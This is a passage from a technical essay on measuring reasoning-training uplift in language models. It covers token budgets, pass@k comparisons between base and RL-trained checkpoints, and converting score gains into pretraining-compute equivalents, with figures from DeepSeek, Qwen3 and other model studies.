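Ord calculates the gain from training first and the gain from longer answers second, so any gain that needs both is credited to length. Claude 3.5 was measured only once on each test, so we don't know what it would score with answers 30 times as long. If it could make little use of the extra tokens, calculating the gain from length first would credit nearly all the improvement to training. Ord accepts that RL is what made long reasoning productive. His result is therefore best read as saying that most of the improvement requires the extra compute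 of longer answers each time. It doesn't show that the same improvement was available without RL.

The estimate also extends the line beyond the data to get 3.7's score at 3.5's length, because 3.7 writes more than 3.5 even with thinking off. If the true curve flattens at the lower end, 3.7's score there would be higher, and so would the RL boost. Ord acknowledges that the relationship can't be a straight line close to 0% or 100%, but finds that the RL boost remains substantially smaller than the inference gain with any sigmoid.

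If Claude 3.7 also had improvements unrelated to RL, the RL boost is overstated, which would strengthen Ord's conclusion. Claude 3.5 is also a finished chat model rather than a base model, so the split can at most describe the reasoning training that came after ordinary post-training, not the whole uplift from V3-Base to R1.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raises a different objection in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. It argues that models may use more tokens because they are completing larger tasks, which would also take a person longer. It proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. The argument is conceptual, and its charts use invented data. The objection matters for claims about progress from one generation of models to the next, but it does not affect Ord's split of the Claude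 gain because both models answered the same questions.

### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

Open weights allow a similar comparison without guessing which models are related, because users can switch thinking on or off in each Qwen3 model. The table shows how many points thinking adds, calculated from the Qwen Team's scores.

| Test | 0.6B | 8B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +7.3 | +46.9 | +50.4 | +45.6 |
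| AIME 2025 | +12.5 | +46.4 | +52.7 | +56.8 |
| MATH-500 | +22.4 | +10.0 | +8.6 | +6.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | +8.7 | +34.7 | +34.4 | +35.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | +5.0 | +22.7 | +13.8 | +8.2 |
| MMLU-Redux | +11.0 | +8.0 | +5.2 | +3.5 |
| IFEval | +4.7 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +0.2 |

Both modes had the same output limit, but the Qwen Team used slightly different sampling settings and a different prompt for code. Thinking helps most on competition maths and code, and hardly at all on following instructions. The smallest model gains little on AIME, where most problems are too hard for it in either mode, but a lot on the easier MATH-500.

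These differences support Ord's view that much of a reasoning model's advantage on hard maths depends on longer answers. They don't fully separate the effect of length from the other effects of post-training, because the non-thinking mode is also a product of post-training. The Qwen Team added it to Qwen3-32B in the second round of SFT, after the RL on reasoning problems, and trained both modes in the final round of RL.

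That final round raised the non-thinking score on GPQA Diamond from 50.4% to 54.6%, while the thinking score slipped from 69.0% to 68.4%. The benefit of thinking shrank from 18.6 points to 13.8, mostly because the non-thinking mode had improved. Since developers can improve the non-thinking mode with further training, it is no substitute for the base model.

Including the real base scores on GPQA gives very different shares for two models in the same family:

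| Model | Base | Non-thinking | Thinking | Thinking's share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 68.4 | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.5 | 62.9 | 71.1 | 35% |

Sampling error on 198 questions could account for part of the contrast, and the base models' prompts included solved examples. Still, applying one model's share to the other would give an answer wrong by a factor of about two.

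### Accuracy at different token budgets

Switching thinking on or off tests only two settings. Qwen3 also allows settings in between. When the reasoning reaches a chosen length, the software interrupts it and inserts an instruction to answer from the reasoning so far. The Qwen Team found that the 235-billion-parameter model improved smoothly on four maths, coding and science benchmarks as this limit was raised, and expected further gains beyond 32,000 tokens.

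The token budget can greatly change how much of a gain seems to come from length. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested a later model, Qwen-3.8-Flash, in a game where teams have to defuse a bomb. In 216 rounds per setting, teams succeeded in 20.4% with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens, and 59.7% with no cap. Thinking therefore added about 10 points with the cap and 39 without it. Capped teams had fewer timeouts than teams without thinking but took slightly more wrong actions, so the first few thousand tokens helped teams act in time more than act correctly.

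On easier questions, longer answers can add little accuracy. *Think or Not?* (2025) measured a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. On MMLU-Pro, thinking raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.1% and average length from 209 to 952 tokens. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, full thinking scored 83.9% with 448 tokens, but a method that adaptively shortened the reasoning scored 84.5% with 136.

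Longer reasoning can also lower scores. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without thinking and 0.819 with it when the prompt contained one solved example. Gemma 4 31B scored about the same in both modes on four tasks where it was already close to the maximum.

The measured gain also depends on whether the tester shortens answers by cutting off a reasoning model's thinking or by having the model skip it. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared the two at similar token use. With 700 tokens on AMC 2023, the model scored 51.3% when it skipped thinking and 28.9% when it did not. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking scored higher on a single attempt. At 700 tokens, the measured gain over a base model would therefore be about 22 points larger if the reasoning model skipped thinking than if its thinking was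 cut off.

### Matching both models on budget

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) provides the broadest comparison at fixed budgets, covering 20 RL-trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. These models had already learned long reasoning through distillation before RL, so the results show what RL adds after distillation, not the total gain over a base model.

Yang's method starts from a simple identity:

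score at a budget = share of answers finished within it × accuracy of the finished answers

RL can raise the score by helping the model finish in time, which Yang calls finishing, or by making finished answers right more often, which Yang calls reliability. (The study separates out a third, very small part for problems that only one of the two models solves.)

The starting models often ran out of room at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, where 82% of the changes in score on physics and maths came from whether models finished their answers. A larger token limit would have produced many of these gains without RL. On the problems where the RL models did better at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%, but the starting models reached 80% on the same problems when given 64,000 tokens. On the problems where the RL models did better at 8,000 tokens, they scored 65%, while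 the starting models scored 38% at that limit and 59% at 64,000 tokens.

The results differ at each model's training cap, the longest answer its developers allowed during RL. For 16 of the 20 models, the starting model already finished at least 93% of its physics answers at that cap. For these models, reliability added 3.2 points on average, and finishing more answers added only 0.2. RL had therefore improved them even where length was not a constraint, and on a subject that made up little of the training data for most of them. On recent competition maths, the subject they had trained on, reliability added about 8 points where the starting model finished at least 90% of its answers.

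Here too, the shares depend on how the gain is divided. Yang's formula counts the joint effect of finishing more answers and getting more of them right as part of the gain from finishing. The problems that a model newly finishes also tend to be harder, which lowers its average accuracy on finished answers. For the four models whose starting points often hit the training cap, reliability added 0.2 points under the main formula but 2.1 when Yang counted only problems that both models finished.

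A small token budget can bias the measured uplift in either direction. RL with a short training cap teaches a long-winded model to be brief, so a test with a small budget favours the trained model. But RL applied directly to a base model tends to lengthen its answers. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, Yang found that Qwen2.5-7B finished 98% of its answers, while Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a zero-RL model trained from it, finished only 65%. That budget would penalise the trained model for the long reasoning it had learned. Yang recommends comparing models with a token budget at or above the training cap.

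### Reporting uplift with its budget

An uplift should therefore come as a curve over the token budget B:

U(B) = A(later checkpoint, B) − A(earlier checkpoint, B)

If a full curve takes too much compute, two stated token budgets per answer are a workable minimum: one near the length the earlier checkpoint normally writes, and one at or above the length cap used in RL training. Testing both checkpoints at both budgets gives four scores, and publishing all four lets readers see how each model's score changes with a larger budget. The tester should also report the average number of tokens used, the share of answers that hit the limit, and whether the software cut those answers off or asked the model to conclude. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures inference budgets in attempts, so its curves show how scores change with more attempts rather than with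 longer answers.

An uplift used to correct a compute estimate should be measured at the same token budget as the undisclosed model's score. Developers usually publish scores obtained with large token budgets. For a zero-RL pair, an uplift measured at 2,000 tokens would miss most of the benefit of long reasoning. Subtracting it would leave that benefit in the score and make the compute estimate too high.

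## Could the base model already solve the problems?

A model can also use extra inference compute by attempting the same problem many times. A base model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will nearly always fail it on a single attempt. RL could raise the score on such problems just by making the model produce those correct solutions more often. To measure how much of an uplift comes from this, researchers compare the two checkpoints at pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

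### Estimating pass@k

The obvious method is to draw k attempts at each problem and see whether any is correct, but the result depends heavily on luck. A steadier method is to draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of k from the n would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts at a problem are correct. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 56 of them leave out both correct attempts, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. A simpler calculation treats the success rate as exactly 20% and gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The formula above is unbiased, but the simpler calculation gives too low an answer on average, because overestimating the success rate raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

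The score on a test is the average over its problems, so uplift becomes a function of k:

U(k) = pass@k of the later checkpoint − pass@k of the earlier one

The gap between the trained and base models can change sign as the number of attempts per problem increases. For example, a base model might have a 10% chance of solving any problem on a test on each attempt, while the trained model always solves the same 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model is 50 points ahead on one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at nine attempts and is 40 points ahead by 100.

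### Where base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this crossing in public models. Their maths comparisons used zero-RL pairs built on Llama 3.1 8B and on Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They also tested code and visual reasoning, where the checkpoint before RL had usually already been through instruction tuning or distillation. The largest k was 128 on most maths tests and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

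The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. The base and trained models also solved largely the same problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of LiveCodeBench problems, the earlier checkpoint solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the earlier checkpoint did not solve.

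Yue and colleagues also ran RL on Qwen2.5-7B themselves, training on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, and testing on 821 others.

| Checkpoint | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
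| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 450 steps, the trained model scored 18 points higher than the base model on the Omni-MATH test at k = 1, but 5 points lower at k = 256. The 5-point deficit is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. But the base model overtakes the trained one less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. On MATH-500, the trained model was still slightly ahead at k = 256 after 150 steps, as were the models trained with five other RL algorithms.

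The small training set may also have contributed to the loss. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps make about 29 passes through the same 2,000 problems. Training accuracy kept rising, to 42.5%, while test accuracy levelled off. A model trained this many times on so few problems might lose variety that training on a broader set would preserve.

The large uplifts at k = 1 also call for some caution. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no solved examples, and the base models often produced badly formatted answers. Repeated attempts overcome bad formatting as well as bad reasoning, so part of the drop in uplift from k = 1 to k = 256 comes from formatting.

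There is a simple reason to expect RL to favour solutions that the base model can already find. In the algorithm DeepSeek used, each attempt is graded against the others at the same problem. If all the attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With n attempts and a success rate of p, the chance of getting both successes and failures is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

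The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 15% if the model solves the problem once in 100 tries on average, and 1.6% if it solves it once in 1,000. Problems that are much too hard for the base model therefore contribute almost nothing to training at first, although the model may begin to solve them as it improves on easier ones.

Distillation has no such limit, because the student learns from solutions it did not have to find. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the model DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into it, and the distilled model stayed well ahead at every k they tested. An uplift between a base model and its distilled version may therefore persist at large k, where an uplift from RL alone would vanish.

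Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the reasoning of RL-trained models already lies within what their base models would write. They base this partly on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. The RL model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model. But the solutions came from only two AIME problems, and an average over hundreds of tokens can be low even when the whole solution depends on a few very unlikely ones.

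### Right answers from wrong reasoning

At large k, some of a base model's apparent successes on maths tests could be luck, because pass@k counts a correct final answer however the model reached it. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 12% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 128 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore count an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. They use the same formula for pass@k, but c is now the number of attempts that meet both conditions. Their main comparison is between Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained from it by RL, on five maths tests with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

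The base model caught up with the trained model when only the answer counted, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which was held after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts. On Minerva the trained model showed no improvement, perhaps because many of the problems are in physics and need answers in a freer form than the whole numbers used in training.

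The weak point of this evidence is the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of R1, which Wen and colleagues used to check whether each piece of reasoning was sound. They ran it several times on each solution, tried lenient and strict ways of combining the verdicts, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. But because it was trained on R1's long explanations, it might still be more likely to reject a base model's terse but valid solution than a trained model's full one.

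Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to check whether the models had reached correct answers by luck. On GSM8K problems that the models rarely got right, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 it solved, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On hard AIME 2024 problems, after removing those that were easy to guess and leaving out one unclear case, the base model had a sound solution for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. These numbers are small, but the base models' curves also crossed the trained models' in the larger set of code results, where a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

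Lucky answers therefore probably exaggerate the base model's reach on AIME, especially at k = 1,024, but they can't explain the crossing everywhere.

Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that RL favours sound reasoning even when the reward checks only the answer. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, p the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. For a large group of attempts, the average advantage of a sound attempt is

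(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

This is positive whenever α is greater than β. If α is 0.9, β is 0.3 and p is 0.2, sound attempts get an average advantage of about +0.97 and flawed ones about −0.24. The proof helps explain why a trained model's correct answers tend to rest on better reasoning. It doesn't show that RL creates new abilities, because the model has to produce a sound attempt before the update can make it more likely.

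### Problems the base model never solved

A more direct way to show a new ability is to find problems that the trained model solves and the earlier checkpoint never does. *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, reports such problems after an unusually long RL run. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* suggests that earlier experiments stayed within one domain, such as maths, and stopped before the model had explored enough to find anything new. They say *ProRL* also acknowledges some loss of coverage, measured by pass@k. Another RL study they cite, *AceReason-Nemotron*, reports gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024, with a lasting advantage on recent programming problems.

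These results are evidence against the claim that RL can never extend what a model solves in a realistic number of attempts, but they don't prove that the earlier checkpoint had no chance. If a model fails n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is roughly 3/n. Failing 256 times is compatible with a success rate as high as about 1.2%, and failing 1,024 times with one as high as about 0.3%.

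For this reason, no finite number of attempts can separate a new ability from a very rare one. The distinction matters less as the base model's success rate falls. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts can't solve the problem in practice, so RL that raises the rate to one in two gives users solutions they couldn't get before. Together, the studies suggest that moderate RL on one domain mostly makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely, while longer and broader RL can sometimes do more.

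### Tool use

Maths and code may be the domains where a base model is most likely to have seen the necessary methods during pretraining. Oh and colleagues instead tested tasks that require a model to use tools. BFCL requires the model to call software functions over several turns, WebShop requires it to find and buy a specified product in a simulated shop, and ACEBench mixes simple and multi-step tool calls. The tests check the model's actions or the state they lead to, so a lucky guess at the final answer gets no credit. The researchers gave each model in their 14 pairs 128 attempts at every task.

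Its measure, which gives the study its title, starts with how much a model gains from retrying. For a budget of K attempts,

S(K) = average over k = 1 … K − 1 of [pass@K − pass@k] / (1 − pass@1)

The sharpening tax is S(K) for the base model minus S(K) for the post-trained one. A base model that goes from 10% at K = 1 to 19% at K = 2 has S(2) = 0.10, and a post-trained model that goes from 60% to 62% has S(2) = 0.05. The tax is then +0.05, even though the post-trained model scores far higher at both values of K.

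At 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark, so post-training reduced the benefit of further attempts in most cases. The base model did not necessarily overtake the post-trained model in all of these cases, but it clearly did in some. On WebShop, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 base model solved 87.6% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 56.0% for the post-trained version. The post-trained model was able to solve 26.0% of tasks on every attempt, while the base model solved none that consistently.

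On WebShop, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 base model caught up with its trained checkpoint at about three attempts, while the 4-billion-parameter base model had still not caught up after 128. Where this pattern holds, the uplift measured at 10 attempts (k = 10) could be positive for small pairs but negative for a large one.

These results depend on the light framework, or harness, that Oh and colleagues gave the base models. It lists the available tools, explains the format for calling them, and stops the model before it generates the tool's reply itself, but it contains no solved tasks. The table gives averages over eight pairs. Oh and colleagues always tested the post-trained models in their usual setup.

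| Test | Attempts | Base, no harness | Base, with harness | Post-trained | Uplift, no harness | Uplift, with harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 1 | 5.6 | 15.6 | 42.8 | +37.2 | +27.2 |
| BFCL | 32 | 15.2 | 49.1 | 61.9 | +46.7 | +12.8 |
| WebShop | 1 | 6.3 | 9.7 | 27.2 | +20.9 | +17.5 |
| WebShop | 32 | 39.5 | 49.2 | 51.8 | +12.3 | +2.6 |
| ACEBench | 1 | 44.2 | 42.6 | 76.2 | +32.0 | +33.6 |
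| ACEBench | 32 | 89.2 | 87.7 | 87.4 | −1.8 | −0.3 |

On BFCL without the harness, the uplift grows from 37 to 47 points as the number of attempts rises to 32, whereas with the harness it falls from 27 to 13. Six of the eight base models scored zero without the harness, and more attempts don't help a model whose tool calls the software can't read. A tester who didn't use the harness would conclude that post-training had created the ability to use tools.

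A second caveat is that Oh and colleagues turned thinking mode off wherever a post-trained model had one. This makes the compute used per attempt more nearly equal, but it also removes the long answers that produce much of a reasoning model's advantage. They repeated the BFCL test with thinking on for two large pairs, from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. Thinking raised the post-trained models' scores, yet the base models still caught up at large k. However, the count of 36 out of 42 applies only to models answering without extended thinking.

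To see what RL does by itself, Oh and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, a common RL algorithm, on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Its pass@1 rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, while its pass@128 fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. They then varied the temperature during training, raising it for puzzles the model kept failing and lowering it for those it had mastered. This version reached 61.1% at pass@1 and 69.7% at pass@128. RL alone can therefore narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but how much depends on the training method.

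### A few decisive tokens

If RL mainly makes existing solutions easier to reach, a small change to the base model's output might be enough to reach them. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested this with a token-swapping experiment on Qwen3-4B. Using the RL model's choice for about 4% of the tokens raised the base model's score on the 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%. The RL model itself scored 19.3%, so the swaps recovered 90.5% of the RL gain, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%.

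The base model could therefore write 96% of a successful solution, but it could not easily supply the other 4%. When the software started each answer with the RL model's usual opening word and then inserted the base model's most probable token at the points of disagreement, the score reached only 14.7%. Rules that forced the model to write "Wait", as reasoning models often do before checking their work, lowered the score. About three quarters of the replacements in a sample of successful answers were ordinary changes of wording, with no obvious pattern to copy.

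Another test tried to imitate RL by sampling the base model's high-probability answers more often. This raised the score on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, well short of the RL model's 84.4%, and did not consistently help on AIME. So even if RL only changes how often a model uses abilities it already has, it does so more selectively than by favouring the most probable answers.

The study also measured both models, and a larger pair, at many values of k. The uplift is in percentage points.

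| Attempts | Qwen3-4B base | Qwen3-4B after RL | Uplift | Qwen3-8B base | Qwen3-8B after RL | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | +9.5 | 19.8 | 28.3 | +8.6 |
| 4 | 20.8 | 29.6 | +8.8 | 27.3 | 42.6 | +15.2 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | +8.4 | 38.6 | 50.1 | +11.5 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | +8.6 | 50.2 | 57.4 | +7.2 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | +4.6 | 58.1 | 60.6 | +2.6 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | −0.2 | 68.3 | 66.8 | −1.5 |

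The uplift can grow before it shrinks. For the 8-billion-parameter pair, it is almost twice as large at four attempts as at one. By 256 attempts, it is within the margin of error of zero for both pairs. Some of the base models' late successes may be lucky guesses, though, because the grading checked only final answers.

The mixture of the two 4-billion-parameter models scored 67.5% at k = 256, higher than either model alone. Its lead over the RL model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. The RL model's choices were therefore useful on more problems than it solved by itself. This makes a trained model's pass@k weaker evidence of what it learned, because RL can teach useful decisions and reduce variety at the same time, and pass@k at large k measures the net effect.

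### Which k a compute estimate needs

The correction for compute does not depend on whether RL adds new abilities or only makes existing ones easier to access. The correction removes what RL added to a published score, and developers usually publish pass@1, often averaged over several attempts. The curve of score against compute also uses pass@1. An analyst therefore has to subtract the pass@1 uplift, U(1), even if the base model could eventually have solved every problem. Using the uplift at k = 256 from the Qwen3-4B pair would subtract almost nothing and leave almost all of the RL gain in the compute estimate.

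Some published scores come from other procedures, such as majority voting, and U(1) may be the wrong figure for them. In majority voting, a model answers many times and submits its most frequent answer. A correct answer that appears only once in 16 attempts counts as a success under pass@16 but will usually lose the vote. In the results of Zhang, Lu and colleagues, the base model scored 16.7% and the RL model 25.8% on the 120 AIME problems with voting over 16 attempts. The uplift of 9.2 points is nearly the same as at pass@1, but the two could differ on other tests.

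If RL hardly changes pass@256 on maths problems, that score could be a better guide than pass@1 to a closed model's pretraining, and an outsider who can query the model often enough could measure it. The analyst would need to fit a new curve to the pass@256 scores of models with known compute, using a test that is difficult to pass by guessing and hard enough that strong models don't score close to 100%. MATH-500 is too easy, since Qwen2.5-7B already reaches 96% on it. The method would be riskier for tool use, where post-training lowered the coverage of Gemma 4's largest model on WebShop by more than 30 points.

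## How much pretraining compute is the gain worth?

Pass@1 uplift is measured in percentage points, but a point on an easy test is not worth the same as a point on a hard one. The compute-equivalent gain, G, puts uplifts on different tests in a common unit by expressing each as the multiple of pretraining compute that would have raised the score by the same amount.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the measure to compare many ways of improving a finished model, from adding solved examples to the prompt to teaching the model to use a web browser. They calculate it in four steps:

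1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide to get G = C′ / C.

Step 3 is the difficult one because usually nobody has trained the larger model. If a small improved model beats a large plain one, the large model's training compute divided by the small model's is a lower bound on G. In one case that Davidson and colleagues examined, a model with 6 billion parameters generated 100 solutions to each school maths problem, and the one that a trained checker rated highest was used as the answer. This model beat one with 175 billion parameters and no checker, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so G was above 26.

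This shortcut doesn't work for DeepSeek. R1 beats Llama 3.1-405B on GPQA Diamond with less than a tenth of the pretraining compute, but V3 does too, so the bound doesn't measure what R1's training added.

### Reading the gain off a curve

The alternative is to fit a curve f of score against compute, using only models without reasoning training. Write S₂ for the RL model's score, and S₁ and C₁ for the reference model's score and actual compute. Inverting the curve at the RL model's score gives

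G = f⁻¹(S₂) / C₁

Davidson and colleagues use this formula where they have enough data to fit a curve, and Epoch AI applied it to reasoning models. It gives a sensible answer if the reference model lies on the curve. If it doesn't, the result mixes two things:

f⁻¹(S₂) / C₁ = [f⁻¹(S₂) / f⁻¹(S₁)] × [f⁻¹(S₁) / C₁]

The first bracket is the gain from the reference model to the RL model. The second is how far the reference model was already ahead of or behind the models on the curve before the training under study.

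On the crude line through Llama 3.1-405B, DeepSeek R1's score corresponds to nearly 600 times its actual pretraining compute. But V3's score of 59.1% is also far above the line and corresponds to about 54 times its actual compute. Dividing the compute the line implies for R1 by the compute it implies for V3 gives a factor of only 11.

Models often lie this far off a curve. In Epoch AI's data, Llama 3-70B, Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each took about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and none of them is a reasoning model. On the hardest level of MATH they scored 22%, 39% and 58%. Scores on that test rise by around 17 points for every tenfold increase in compute, so the 36-point gap between the lowest and highest corresponds to about a 130-fold difference in compute.

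To measure what training added in a pair, it is therefore better to divide by the compute that the curve implies for the reference model than by its actual compute. This assumes that the model's own family would follow the same curve shifted sideways, with the same efficiency advantage at every scale. The assumption may be wrong, but dividing by actual compute would attribute all of V3's lead to R1's training.

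### A simpler formula

Over a short range the curve is nearly straight. If it rises by s points for every tenfold increase in compute, an uplift of U points is worth

G ≈ 10^(U / s)

This formula doesn't include the height of the line or the reference model's compute, so a reference model above or below the line causes no error as long as the slope is right. Davidson and colleagues use the same reasoning for a method that trains solution checkers on each step of a solution. A model with 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher, and the method added 8 points, so its gain was equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute.

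### DeepSeek on GPQA Diamond

R1 scores 12.4 points above V3 on GPQA Diamond. At Epoch AI's slope of about 12 points per tenfold increase,

G ≈ 10^(12.4 / 12) ≈ 11

A curve with a floor of 25% (the score from guessing among four options), a ceiling of 100% and a maximum slope of 12 gives the same answer, because both scores lie near its middle.

The slope is uncertain. In Epoch AI's tests, Llama 3.1-70B scored 45% and Llama 3.1-405B scored 51% with 4.8 times the compute, or about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute. Each score has a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points, so the slope for this family alone could easily be half or nearly twice that. The table shows the result for slopes of 9, 12 and 15, using DeepSeek's and Alibaba's published scores.

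| Comparison | Uplift on GPQA Diamond | G at slope 9 | G at slope 12 | G at slope 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 to R1 | 12.4 | 24 | 11 | 7 |
| V3 to R1-Zero | 16.7 | 72 | 25 | 13 |
| Dev1 to Dev2 (RL on reasoning problems) | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL after distillation | 5.7 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, base to thinking mode | 23.6 | 420 | 93 | 37 |

These figures illustrate the method and are not reliable estimates. The top two rows use V3 as the baseline because DeepSeek gives no GPQA score for V3-Base, but V3 had already learned from an earlier R1. The bottom row starts from a base model, but it uses a slope that Epoch AI measured mostly on chat models, and the prompt changed between the two scores. The figures for single RL stages look modest partly because both starting checkpoints had already learned from solutions by RL-trained models.

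Sampling error widens the range further. With a standard error of 3.3 points, as in the earlier example with 198 questions, the 95% interval for R1's uplift over V3 is about 6 to 19 points. At a slope of 12, G could be from 3 to 38.

Even at the low end, the gain is large for the compute used. R1's extra training took 5% to 20% as much compute as pretraining, depending on whether we use DeepSeek's GPU-hours or the earlier estimate Epoch AI used. Adding that compute to the divisor would reduce the central figure only from 11 to between 9 and 10.

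G doesn't include the compute needed to run the model, which Davidson and colleagues report separately. If a developer used 11 times the pretraining compute and split the increase equally between parameters and data, the model would have about 3.3 times as many parameters, and generating each token would take about 3.3 times as much compute. R1 uses the same compute per token as V3 but generates many more tokens, so which route takes less compute in total depends on how long R1's answers are and how many people use it.

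There seems to be no newer published slope for GPQA Diamond. Zhang and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond scores for models with known compute, and a more flexible curve looked much the same. They also fitted a GPQA curve to one period's open-weight models, intending 98% of models to score below it. The curve worked nearly as well for the next period, up to March 2025, when the share of new models below it stayed within 2 percentage points of that target. These results give some support for the curve's shape and stability, but they don't settle whether the slope is 9 or 15.

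### Where the conversion fails

Near the top of a test's score range, a few points can be worth almost any amount of compute. For a model that improves from 90% to 95% on a test with the same curve as above, the straight-line formula gives a gain of 2.6, while the curve gives 16. If errors in the answer key limit even a perfect model to 97%, and the curve's steepest slope stays the same, the gain becomes 98. Ho and colleagues note that such errors can hold scores below 100%, but the height of the ceiling is usually a guess. DeepSeek's scores on MATH-500, 90.2% for V3 and 97.3% for R1, fall in this range, so a G calculated from them isn't trustworthy. If the RL model's score is above the ceiling of the fitted curve, G is undefined.

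G can also be large because pretraining compute makes little difference on the test, rather than because the new training helps a lot. At a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 5-point uplift is worth a factor of 2.6, but at a slope of 1 point it is worth a factor of 100,000.

Davidson and colleagues had this problem with Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model that had further training on maths and science papers. On MATH, the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, so G was above 67. A line fitted to PaLM's scores gave an estimate of 1,700, or 1.2 million when Minerva also used majority voting. Davidson and colleagues found some of these figures implausibly high. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, which may have made the line too flat.

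The formula's result is meaningless when scores fall as pretraining compute rises. In another case, the improvement was having a 52-billion-parameter model reason step by step before answering. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, a 175-billion-parameter model without such reasoning scored lower than the smaller model, and the formula returned a gain of 0.05. Taken literally, this means step-by-step reasoning is as harmful as cutting compute by a factor of 20, yet it raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points. On the other seven datasets, the gain was between 1.2 and 2.

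GPQA Diamond scores are also flat at low compute. Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP do no better than guessing, and some do worse because they don't follow the answer format. Qwen2.5-7B took about 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train if it used 18 trillion tokens, the figure Epoch AI lists for the 72-billion-parameter version. The most-studied zero-RL pairs are therefore too small for their gains to be converted into pretraining compute, at least on this test.

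The curve must also exclude models trained with RL, because otherwise the baseline would include part of the effect being measured. Suppose half the models at every level of compute had gained 12.4 points from RL. The fitted curve would then be 6.2 points too high. For a model whose reference was on the original curve, dividing by actual compute would give a G of about 3 instead of 11. The simpler formula would avoid this error, because raising the whole line doesn't change its slope. But if the RL-trained models were mostly at the high end of the compute range, the line would also be too steep, and even the simpler formula would make G too low.

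This problem affects Epoch AI's trend to some extent, because its data include DeepSeek-R1. It would probably affect a newer trend more, because so many recent models have had reasoning training.

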